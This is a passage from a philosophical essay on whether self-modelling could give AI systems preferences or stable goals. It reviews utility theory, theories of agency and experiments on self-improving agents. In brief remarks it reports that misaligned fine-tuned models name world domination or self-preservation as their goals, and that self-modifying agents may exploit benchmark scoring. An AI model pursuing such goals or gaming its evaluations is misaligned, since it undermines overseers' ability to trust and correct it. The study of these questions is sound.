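If the third step means that a self-model makes a system conscious, the argument also needs a theory of consciousness as a premise. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* includes self-modelling as one of 20 features, which it weights differently under 13 views of consciousness. Overall, it finds that the evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively.

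Higher-order theories are the most favourable to the step from self-model to self-awareness, because they hold that a mental state is conscious when the system has a thought about being in that state. Lindsey's fourth condition is close to this requirement, so it matters that he did not test it directly. Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether their results are of the right kind. But even if a higher-order theory is correct, the self-description that Kleene's theorem provides is not enough, because a quine's text specifies what the program does whenever it runs and does not represent the program's current state.

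## Whether preferences can be derived from self-modelling

A system might know its present states, and know that they are its own, without favouring any future over another. If so, the fourth step of the reconstructed argument, from self-awareness to preferences, fails. Four proposals might support the step by deriving preferences from a system's stability, the consistency of its choices, its need to understand itself, or its attitudes to its own desires. Each depends on something that makes one result better for the system than another, and self-modelling does not obviously provide it.

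### Stability

FixDT uses a separate utility function to rank an agent's self-fulfilling beliefs. A commenter on Demski's account proposed defining utility by stability instead, so that a system prefers state A to state B if it tends to move from B to A. For example, if at each step a system moves from B to A with probability 0.2 and from A to B with probability 0.1, in the long run it spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, so A has the higher utility. If this definition were right, a theorem that guaranteed convergence would also guarantee preferences.

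A ball in a valley is a simple test of this definition. If the ground at distance x from the lowest point has height x², friction brings the ball to rest at x = 0 wherever it starts. This point maximizes the function u(x) = −x², so by this definition the ball prefers the bottom of the valley. But the ball has no model of itself or of anything else. It would roll to the bottom even if there were a fire there. A hiker who wanted to get as low as possible would cross a low ridge to reach a deeper valley, but the ball would not.

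The definition also leaves no room for mistakes. A chess program that falls into the same trap in every game tends towards lost positions, so it would count as preferring to lose. A defender could count a tendency as a preference only if it depends on expected results and how the system ranks them. This excludes the ball, but it assumes the ranking that the definition was supposed to explain. Without that condition, valuing enters the argument only because the definition calls a tendency a preference.

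Conversations between language models raise the same problem. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of one model, the debates drifted towards a style typical of that model. The better evidence for this is that repeated runs ended in similar places, and that models still diverged from one another when neither speaker had a side to defend. The paper's separation score is weak evidence, because it exceeds their threshold of 1 even for two models whose conversations end in exactly the same region.

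Anthropic had already reported a more extreme case. As Ko and Geiping describe it, over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to exchanges of symbols. By the stability definition, the model prefers this state. But Ko and Geiping mention a simpler possible explanation, that each copy replies a little more warmly than its partner did. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would increase almost sevenfold in 20 replies without either copy comparing outcomes.

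*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that models receiving only each other's output often become repetitive, but this is weak evidence that they like repetition. Better evidence of a preference would be a model giving up something else to return to a repetitive state.

### Coherence

Demski replied to the commenter that a choice between fixed points is a choice between probability distributions, which standard utility theory already covers. That theory concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its main theorem in the 1940s, using four conditions:

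1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance (short of certainty) of getting C instead.

*If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected value of u is higher.*

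For a traveller who likes Rome best and Oslo least, we can set the utilities u(Rome) = 1 and u(Oslo) = 0. If she is indifferent between a ticket to Paris and a gamble with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of Oslo, then u(Paris) = 0.7. This number summarises preferences she already has. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that yields probabilities as well as utilities, but it also starts from preferences.

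Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent has reason to satisfy such conditions. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome, and will pay one euro to exchange a ticket for one she prefers. Starting with a ticket to Oslo, she pays to exchange it for Paris, then Rome, then Oslo again. She now has her original ticket and three euros less.

The traveller, like the program that cycled between chess, draughts and go, loses only by the standards of preferences she already has. A traffic light also cycles through three states and uses electricity as it does so, but nobody has exploited it, because it has no preference about its colour or its electricity. The argument also assumes that the traveller considers each offer separately, since she could refuse the first exchange if she foresaw the whole series.

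A self-model could help an agent discover a cycle in its preferences, but would not determine how to remove the cycle. If a traveller prefers Oslo to Rome, Rome to Paris, and Paris to Oslo, reversing the first preference gives the ranking Rome, Paris, Oslo, while reversing the second gives Paris, Oslo, Rome. All six possible rankings are coherent, and so is indifference among the three cities. The traveller therefore can't choose a destination from the requirement of coherence alone.

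Whether choices form a cycle depends on how an observer describes the outcomes. Suppose a ticket machine always replaces Oslo with Paris, Paris with Rome, and Rome with Oslo. If the outcomes are tickets, its choices are cyclic. If the outcomes are exchanges, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to each of these three exchanges and 0 to all others, and the machine always maximises utility. This illustrates Everitt and colleagues' point that every policy maximises some utility function. The observer's function describes what the machine does, but the machine does not use it and would make the same exchanges if they led to a disaster. A representation theorem can show that an agent's preferences fit a utility function, but it assumes that the agent has those preferences.

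### Self-understanding

David Velleman connects self-knowledge to action more directly. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that she does not know what she is doing, and stops until she remembers. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to understand what they are doing as they do it. On his account, an intention is a prediction about one's own action, made in order to make the prediction come true. Once a person expects to go to the library, going will make sense to her and staying at home will puzzle her, so her desire to understand herself gives her a further motive to go.

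Suppose a woman's desire to understand herself adds 2 to the strength of her motives for whichever action she expects to take. Her other motives have strength 5 for going to the library and 4 for staying at home. If she expects to go, going wins by 7 to 4. If she expects to stay, staying wins by 6 to 5. Both predictions are self-fulfilling, so she can determine what she does by adopting one of them. Without the desire, she goes to the library whatever she predicts, so her self-model can forecast her action but not change it.

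In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) shows that a person can confidently predict what she will do without having decided to do it. In one example, neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a person's thoughts, and tell her that she will go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but she still has to decide to walk in order to do it intentionally. She can predict the walk from evidence that it will happen, but she needs reasons in its favour to decide on it. In a more realistic example, someone believes a friend who assures her that she will adopt a child, although she does not yet see the reasons for adopting that the friend expects her to see eventually.

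Velleman can reply to the chip example that the prediction comes true through the chip and not because the person believes it. He also regards reasons as considerations that would make an action intelligible to the person performing it. But intelligibility matters in his account only because he assumes that the person wants it. A laptop's battery indicator predicts the laptop's behaviour without any such desire. Active inference makes a similar assumption, that a system tends to reduce prediction error. In both theories, the drive to match the prediction is an addition to the self-model.

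Even with that drive, a system would need other motives to determine what it does. A miser who expects to hoard and a philanthropist who expects to give can both understand themselves well.

### Self-constitution and shmagency

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009) comes closer to the fourth step. A self-conscious being notices its own impulses and can ask whether to act on them. It then needs a reason, which it gets from a principle that expresses who it takes itself to be, such as a parent or a teacher. A person who acts on such principles unifies her impulses and makes herself into an agent. If she never did this, her impulses would compete and nobody would choose between them.

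A system can represent one of its impulses without asking whether to act on it, so self-modelling does not necessarily create a need for values. A camera, for example, can display "focusing" while it focuses and even predict when it will finish. To ask whether it should focus, it would have to treat some answers as better supported than others. Korsgaard's premise that a self-conscious being needs reasons therefore already includes a form of valuing.

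David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Velleman and Korsgaard are constitutivists, who derive standards for action from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch imagines someone who grants that agents must aim at self-understanding or self-constitution and then asks why he should be an agent. He would be content to be a "shmagent", which resembles an agent but lacks the required aim. Similarly, a person who does not try to checkmate her opponent may not be playing chess, but that fact gives her no reason to play.

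Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so exercising agency. Velleman similarly denies that anyone can demand such a reason from outside agency. Enoch answered in a later paper that being unable to leave a game does not show that its rules matter.

Ferrero's reply, even if correct, covers only beings that ask for reasons. The program that renames its own variable forever has a complete self-description but never asks for reasons. Ferrero might show that agents cannot avoid the standards of agency, but those standards would not apply to a self-modelling system until it became an agent.

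### Endorsing one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes desires to do things from higher-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also want to stop taking it. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stop to be the one that moves him to act. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt holds that only the unwilling addict has what makes someone a person.

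Higher-order desires require self-representation, since nobody can want to resist a craving without representing it. But the wanton might have as good a self-model as the other addict. He could predict his cravings and reason carefully about how to satisfy them, and still not care which desire he acts on. The difference between the two addicts is a further desire, so Frankfurt's account shows how a system that already has desires could come to endorse some of them, but not how a system without desires could acquire any.

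In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson questioned why a higher-order desire should represent the person any more than the craving it is about. If it needs the support of a still higher desire, the regress never ends. If it needs no support, it is unclear why the craving did. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level, and he later compared it to stopping after one has checked a sum and has no doubt about the answer. Watson instead distinguished what a person values from what she merely wants. This gives her values the right kind of authority, but it assumes she already has them.

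A fixed point could end the regress without solving Watson's problem. An addict's craving could include the wish that this very craving prevail, so that it endorses itself and needs no higher desire. The addict's wish to stop could endorse itself in the same way, and the conflict between the two desires would be unchanged.

### Agents without a task

Experiments can test whether systems develop preferences when they receive their own output and have no assigned task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which became its input for the next. Apart from producing text, it could only store memories and send messages to a human operator.

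Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agents carried out projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four they experimented on their own thinking, and in seven they developed philosophical theories about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on themselves | Theories of their own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
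| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agents set themselves aims and pursued them over several cycles. But the prompt described each as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to "proactively choose what to explore". It also said that the system would restart the agent after every response, so the agent could hardly do nothing. In at least one run, the operator added that the agent had to generate its own goals. Szeider set the models' randomness close to zero, which makes it less surprising that three runs of the same model behaved similarly.

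No condition removed the feedback loop, so the experiment can't show what the loop contributed. Since the loop was the same in every run, it doesn't explain why GPT-5 always built things while Opus always philosophised. That difference must come from the models. Szeider thinks the most likely source of the behaviour is training on human text.

One of the Gemini runs bears on Velleman's account. The agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. Its output presented the failed prediction as an exciting discovery, but the prediction had not guided its action in the way an intention in Velleman's sense would have. This is only one case, and the agent had set out to test a forecast, not to carry out a plan.

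### What the prompt and the training contribute

Agents do less when their prompts are shorter. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed ten models in simulated public-service offices, with files on subjects such as hospital staffing and a city budget. The open-ended prompts were a single sentence, such as "Do what you want." The agent read the records in 96.9% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, but produced a document or a self-chosen task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, it wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. In almost a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

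Most of these models are smaller or older than Szeider's, but Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both experiments. In Kozachek and Srivastava's offices, where agents could end their own runs, Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2% of open-ended runs. When it did, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. The two environments differ in other ways, but this suggests that some of the activity Szeider observed came from a set-up that did not let agents stop.

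The models also differed greatly. The share of productive runs was 0% for Gemma-3-12B and 90% for Apertus-8B, though Apertus mostly wrote boilerplate. In an almost empty set of folders, 16.0% of runs were productive, and the models ranked similarly. A model's design and training therefore seem to matter more than whether there is any work to do.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, report much livelier behaviour. They put a coding agent called Eko on a simulated island for 30 hours, with blocks to stack, hills to climb and text files for memory. The thirteen main runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The agents built towers, drew pictures with blocks and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

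In one run, the agent claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then worked out that the cycles had been too fast for real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had given it that standard, so this is better evidence of self-set goals than anything in Szeider's runs.

But Cloos and colleagues had also given Eko a character file, which described it as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers also ran five agents without the character file and with a shorter prompt, but this comparison concerns the suggested character, not self-reference.

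The Eko agents do come closer to what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call authenticity, because each agent's behavior depended partly on its own history. All thirteen started from the same state, but one drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. It had never recorded the trick for jumping onto platforms, and it never climbed one. Its memory helped keep it drawing, much as self-modification could preserve a goal that an indifferent agent had adopted by chance. But the memory files do not explain why a new agent should do anything.

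Training is a more likely source of preferences than self-modelling. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that the tasks an agent sets itself are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt and follow patterns in its training data. According to *Look Before You Leap* (2026), reinforcement learning on assigned tasks can make agents worse at exploring when they have no task.

Training can also change the goals that models state. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. When asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, some answered "World Domination" or "Self-Preservation". The models might not act on these answers, but the answers suggest that a model's account of what it would freely choose can be a product of training.

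Persistent activity doesn't prove that an agent has a goal either. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents can keep following cues in their surroundings without a usable description of their task. In many settings, fine-tuned agents were also more likely to persist with unsuitable actions after the researchers replaced the task. An agent that continues its own project for ten cycles may likewise be extending a text rather than pursuing a goal.

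### A control for self-reference

An experiment that isolated self-reference would have to keep the agent's memory and change only what the memory says about the agent. Swapping notes between two copies of a model would achieve little, because either copy could have written them. Four versions of Szeider's loop would work better:

| What the agent receives at the start of a cycle | What the comparison with the row above tests |
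|---|---|
| No notes | |
| Notes about its work, with neutral text in place of anything about the agent | The effect of memory |
| Complete notes, labelled as another agent's | The effect of describing an agent |
| The same notes, labelled as its own | The effect of taking the description to be about itself |

The prompt should not mention exploration, and the agent should be free to stop. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation of a society of agents, shows how easily a prompt can suggest goals. Its default prompt includes the phrase "no set goal", then lists exploring, surviving, cooperating and competing as things the agents might do. Another version of the prompt omits this passage and gives only the physical rules and the available actions.

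The amount of text an agent produces would be a poor measure of preference. The experimenter could instead offer it a choice between continuing its project for three more cycles and doing something else for six. If the agent has a preference, it should choose the same option when the offer is reworded, and it should change its actions if they no longer lead to the result it chose. Three runs per model would be too few, but 50 runs of each of four versions with six models would take 1,200 runs, half as many as Kozachek and Srivastava's main experiment.

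Even then, a difference between the last two rows might only mean that self-description strengthens preferences the model acquired in training. To test this, the experimenter could train two copies of one model towards opposite goals and leave a third copy indifferent between them. If a self-description strengthened the opposite preferences of the first two copies and had no effect on the third, the preferences would have come from training. The fourth step would be better supported if the indifferent copy developed a stable preference when it took the notes to be about itself, but not when it took them to be about another agent.

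## Whether repeated self-modification settles on goals

A single self-modification may barely change a system's goals, but thousands in a row could change them greatly. If the goals always settled eventually, a defender of the reconstructed argument could say that the system had arrived at goals of its own. Whether they settle, and on what, depends on how each version's goals determine the next version's.

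### Three rules for changing a goal

Suppose a coding agent has to balance speed against readability in the programs it writes. Let g be the weight it gives to speed, between 0 and 1, with the rest going to readability. Each version of the agent sets g for its successor, by one of three rules:

| Rule for the next g | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.8 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5g + 0.2 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 | Approaches 0.4 from any start |
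| 1 − g | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | Alternates forever, unless g starts at 0.5 |
| g | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Stays where it started |

The first rule, 0.5g + 0.2, is a contraction, so Banach's theorem applies. The value 0.4 is already in the rule, since 0.5g + 0.2 equals g + 0.5(0.4 − g), which moves g halfway to 0.4. Under the last rule, the first version's goal is also the final goal.

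In a real agent, the pull towards 0.4 might come from users' ratings or from a benchmark that rewards some speed. It might also come from the underlying language model, which could tend to write balanced instructions for its successor whatever instructions it received. In that case, nobody intended 0.4 and no version need have started with it. This is the defender's best example of a goal that appears through self-modification. But the tendency comes from the model's training, and the same agent with a differently trained model would settle on a different value.

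The rule that leaves g alone describes Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which copies its goal perfectly. But suppose each rewrite adds a random error to g with a standard deviation of 0.03. Under this rule, nothing corrects the errors, so g's typical distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the number of rewrites. After 100 rewrites, that distance is about 0.3, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. Under the first rule, each error halves at every later step, so g typically stays within about 0.035 of 0.4.

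To prevent drift, the modification rule must therefore pull the agent's goal, g, towards some value. An agent could make that value its original goal by storing a copy, g₀, and replacing g with 0.5g + 0.5g₀ at each modification. This works only if no version of the agent rewrites the copy.

### Goertzel's metagoals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that protected parts of this kind would last in an advanced system, which might work around them or persuade someone else to change them. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he proposes instead to give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals should change. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on the metagoal. In the simplest version, the metagoal is to make each change of goals smaller than the last:

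d(next goals, present goals) < c × d(present goals, previous goals),

where d measures the distance between two sets of goals and c is a constant below 1.

If the first change has size s, the changes add up to at most s + cs + c²s + … = s/(1 − c). If the first change in g is 0.1, the total is at most 0.2 when c is 0.5, but it can be as much as 1 when c is 0.9, so g could cross its entire range. An agent that follows the metagoal perfectly will settle, but not necessarily near its original goals.

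The metagoal also doesn't determine where the agent settles. Suppose one agent starts at 0.2 and another at 0.6, and both raise g by 0.1, then by 0.05, then by 0.025 and so on. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, but they end at 0.4 and 0.8, still 0.4 apart. Banach's theorem instead requires any two possible states to move closer together. Goertzel argues that the metagoal would make the system's whole development a contraction on average, but this example shows that the metagoal alone doesn't guarantee that.

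Goertzel expects the system's goals to settle into small fluctuations rather than stop changing, like a damped spring that random kicks keep in motion. The fixed point would be a probability distribution over the system's possible states that stays the same from one long interval to the next. He lists several ways this could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal. A chaotic environment or rare extreme events might push its goals apart faster than the metagoal draws them together. The distance measure might overlook something important, and later modifications might bypass the metagoal. Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and he aims to bias a system's development rather than guarantee the result.

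He thinks that shrinking every change would become too restrictive for a very capable system. A second kind of metagoal therefore allows goals to keep changing, by at most an amount k in each interval. To argue that such a system also has a fixed distribution, Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces of infinite dimension. It has three main conditions:

- **Compactness.** A finite number of template states must come close to every state that the system could reach. Limits on its hardware might ensure this.
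- **Convexity.** A weighted average of two possible patterns of behaviour must also be possible.
- **Continuity.** A small change in the system's present pattern of behaviour must lead to only a small change in later ones.

The system also has to search through possible modifications, perhaps by simulating variants of itself. Goertzel thinks this would take far more computing power than human-like minds have.

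Schauder's theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique. A limit on each change also does not limit the total change, since steps of 0.01 can take g from 0 to 1 in 100 rewrites. Individual agents can keep changing even when the distribution of g is fixed. If each rewrite replaces g with 1 − g, a distribution that gives probability 1/2 to 0.2 and 1/2 to 0.8 is a fixed point because the two values swap, yet every agent reverses its priorities at each step. The limit k rules out swings larger than k, but smaller ones could continue forever.

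Goertzel also considers systems that revise the metagoal and the distance measure themselves. He analyses them using a fixed "super-metric" that the system doesn't use. The designer supplies the metagoal and the initial goals in all these proposals. Goertzel reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of what goals such a system would reach.

### When the tests change too

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) makes a more general argument about Goertzel's need for something fixed, even if only in the analysis. He starts from the observation that when a system modifies itself, one part acts on another, and the part making the change has to stay the same at least until the change is complete. Perrier calls whatever an update leaves unchanged the update's supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. He then asks what happens when updates also act on the supplement,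 in particular on the tests a system uses to tell its own features apart.

Suppose an agent counts itself as fast if it answers within 10 seconds, and it takes 8. An update reduces its time to 7 seconds but also lowers the limit to 5. If the agent describes itself before the update, it carries over the description "fast", but if it describes itself afterward, the description is "slow". The order would have made no difference if the update had left the limit at 10 seconds.

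Perrier puts this into algebra. He writes U for the update, D for the tests and R for the self-description. The expression [U, D] stands for UD − DU, which is zero if the order of U and D doesn't matter. His theorem concerns any R built from D and from operations whose order relative to U doesn't matter. In that case, [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. For example, if the self-description consists of applying the tests twice, then R = D² and

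[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D].

When an update changes the tests, the self-description therefore usually fails to carry over too. But the terms can cancel. For example, if D swaps two labels, D² puts them back and changes nothing, so [U, D²] is zero even if [U, D] is not.

The theorem is about self-descriptions, but it has a consequence for goals. The coding agent's g could settle at 0.4 while its updates kept redefining "speed", first as a program's running time, then as its number of lines, then as the time needed to write it. The agent's goal would keep changing even though g had converged. To establish that a goal is stable, an observer needs a fixed test of whether two goals are the same.

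Perrier concludes that a system which can change its own tests has an identity only relative to what an observer chooses to hold fixed. This goes further than his mathematics, which adds a condition that any unchanging feature must satisfy but does not rule out such features. For example, a system that rewrites all its tests might run on the same processor throughout. The argument also removes grounds for saying that an old goal has survived, but it does not show that a new one has formed.

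### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Perrier cites the Darwin Gödel Machine both as a system with fixed benchmarks and as one that can change its own tests. Its design fits the first description better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with test results. They began with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a body of Python code containing its prompts, tools and working methods. The agent could rewrite the code but not the model. The system then repeated three steps:

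1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studied the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code.
3. The resulting agent attempted tasks from the benchmark. It joined the archive if it still ran and could edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included replacing particular pieces of text instead of whole files, and making several attempts and having a model select the best. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent produced agents that did worse than their parents, but the archive let later versions build on them. The system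 did worse without an archive, and also when the original agent made all the modifications.

A benchmark score can rise because an agent exploits the scoring instead of getting better at the task. The transfer results suggest that such exploitation doesn't explain all of the gains. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved code 59.5%. The agents could still be exploiting weaknesses that the two benchmarks share. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make agents worse in that respect over successive generations.

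The researchers chose the benchmarks that determined what counted as improvement. The agents could not modify the archive or the rule for picking parents. They did set themselves intermediate aims, since each parent decided which feature to add, but the features the researchers describe are ways of solving more coding tasks rather than new goals.

### Evaluators that change

Later systems made more of the process editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces a line of work that includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

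Most of this work kept the evaluation fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets it change as well. The system edits code for agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and for evaluators that judge the results, such as paper reviewers. It divides the search into epochs, and one fixed evaluator grades every agent during each epoch. At the end of an epoch, the system compares that evaluator with rivals on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. If a rival does better, it replaces the current evaluator for the next epoch, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

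On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the researchers combined the benchmark's tests with an evolving code reviewer. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators and 68.8% for the model without either search. For paper writing, the researchers used a panel of four automated reviewers and no human experts. The panel accepted 40.5% of the best agent's papers and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of the best agent's papers.

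The evidence from mathematical proofs is weaker. The best agent's average mark was 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search, with standard errors of about 0.4. It also earned full marks less often than a hand-designed system.

Iacob and colleagues prove that the evaluators eventually stop changing if the system compares them exactly on the whole anchor. Suppose the anchor contains 100 papers of equal weight and the first reviewer judges 60 of them correctly. Each replacement must judge at least one more paper correctly than the reviewer before it, so there can be at most 40 replacements. In practice, the system estimates accuracy from samples. If each estimate can be off by 3 percentage points, the system could accept a new reviewer that is up to 6 points worse than the old one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

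Even with exact comparisons, more than one final evaluator may be possible. Two reviewers might each judge 80 papers correctly, but not the same 80. Because the current evaluator wins ties, whichever reviewer took over first would remain until a better one appeared. The result would depend partly on the order of discovery, much as the result of the rule that leaves g alone depends on where g starts.

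The closest thing to a new standard in these experiments is a rubric that an evolved proof grader wrote for itself, which awards marks for reaching particular milestones. But the system kept that grader because its marks agreed with human marks on the anchor, so the rubric was a new way to measure something people already valued.

Iacob and colleagues also changed the criterion for selecting reviewers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, so they based a quarter of each new reviewer's score on rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. The system's selection criterion changed because the researchers noticed the bias and designed a correction. They acknowledge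 that a poor anchor would let evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to the judgements it contains unless someone adds another objective.

### Improvement without outside feedback

Removing the anchor does not seem to help a system find better standards. Zhang and colleagues, who built the self-rewriting program from Kleene's theorem, review several studies of language models that check their own work. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Other studies found that models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their reasoning and often made their answers worse. Some models failed even when the error had been located.

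A simple calculation shows how the same process can produce both levelling off and decline. Let a be the proportion of a model's answers that are right. Suppose each round of review corrects 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. The next proportion is then

0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.7a + 0.2.

Suppose each round of unaided review corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If a is the proportion right before a round, the proportion afterwards is 0.7a + 0.2, which is a contraction with its fixed point at 2/3. A model that starts with 50% right goes to 55%, then 58.5%, while one that starts with 80% falls to 76%, then 73.2%, and both level off near 67%. If an outside test identifies the right answers so that the model leaves them alone, the rule becomes 0.8a + 0.2, and the proportion approaches 100%. Real rates would change as the easier errors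 disappeared, but the calculation shows why an outside check can matter more than further rounds of review. In unaided review, the standard is the model's own judgement, which comes from its training, and the reviewed studies measured accuracy, not new goals.

A different problem, called model collapse, arises when developers train new models on text from earlier ones. The output becomes less varied with each generation. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a small proportion of AI-generated text can cause this, and compare the outcome to a degenerate fixed point.

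Chance alone can have this effect. Suppose 60% of a model's output is formal and 40% informal, and each new model reproduces the proportions in a limited sample of its predecessor's text. The proportions vary at random until a sample contains only one style, and the other cannot return. Since the proportions stay the same on average, formal writing has a 60% chance of taking over. The process is almost certain to settle on one style, although no step ranks either above the other.

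## Whether a self-model causes or chooses what the system does

The last step of the reconstructed argument requires that a system's self-model affect its behaviour and that the effect amount to a choice. But a laptop's battery indicator can model the laptop accurately and affect nothing except the display. Hofstadter argues that a self can have effects even in a brain whose neurons simply obey the laws of physics, and one of his main examples is a computer made of dominoes.

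### The domino chain

In this chain, springs stand fallen dominoes up again, and signals control when each group falls. *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?* (Maden, 2025) explains that Hofstadter imagines using the chain to test whether 641 is prime. A stretch of dominoes in the results section falls only if the chain finds a divisor. Someone who knows nothing about the calculation points to one of these dominoes and asks why it never falls. One answer is that the domino before it never falls, which is true but only moves the question back by one domino. A better answer is that 641 is prime.

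Hofstadter concludes that the primality of 641 plays a causal role in a physical system of dominoes, because "the most efficient and most insight-affording explanation" depends on it. He says the same about traffic jams, which drivers understand by knowing about rush hour rather than by inspecting the car in front. Neither case involves an extra force, since ordinary physics determines how each domino and car moves. Hofstadter thinks the self is a pattern of this kind, so a person's reasons can explain her behaviour better than a list of the neurons that fired.

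Nenu objects that this confuses reasons with causes. Nothing happens in mathematics, so primality cannot cause anything, whereas Hofstadter wants to explain how a self can make things happen in a brain. Nenu admits that people say a joke's funniness caused a laugh, and that Hofstadter's broad use of "cause" might cover both cases. But he thinks Hofstadter ultimately regards downward causation as a useful illusion, while Maden thinks Hofstadter claims real causal power for the self.

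Varying the example helps separate the reason from the cause. Nobody can stop 641 from being prime, but someone can set the chain to test a different number. If the number is 643, which is also prime, the domino stays up. If it is 645, which is 5 × 129, the domino falls. So whether the domino falls depends on whether the number is prime, because of how someone set up the dominoes. That supports Hofstadter's claim that patterns can have effects. But the chain has no model of itself, so the example gives no special role to self-reference.

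### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the physical parts are enough to produce an effect, the pattern has nothing left to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents his argument as a conflict between four claims:

1. Some events have mental causes.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
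3. Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless independent causes coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as a dropped match sets it on fire.

Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. The second claim implies that events in her brain and muscles are sufficient for the movement. The third implies that her desire is distinct from those events. But the desire depends on her brain, so unlike the lightning, it isn't an independent cause. The fourth claim then implies that her desire has no effect. The same argument applies to a self-model that is distinct from the neurons or transistors it depends on.

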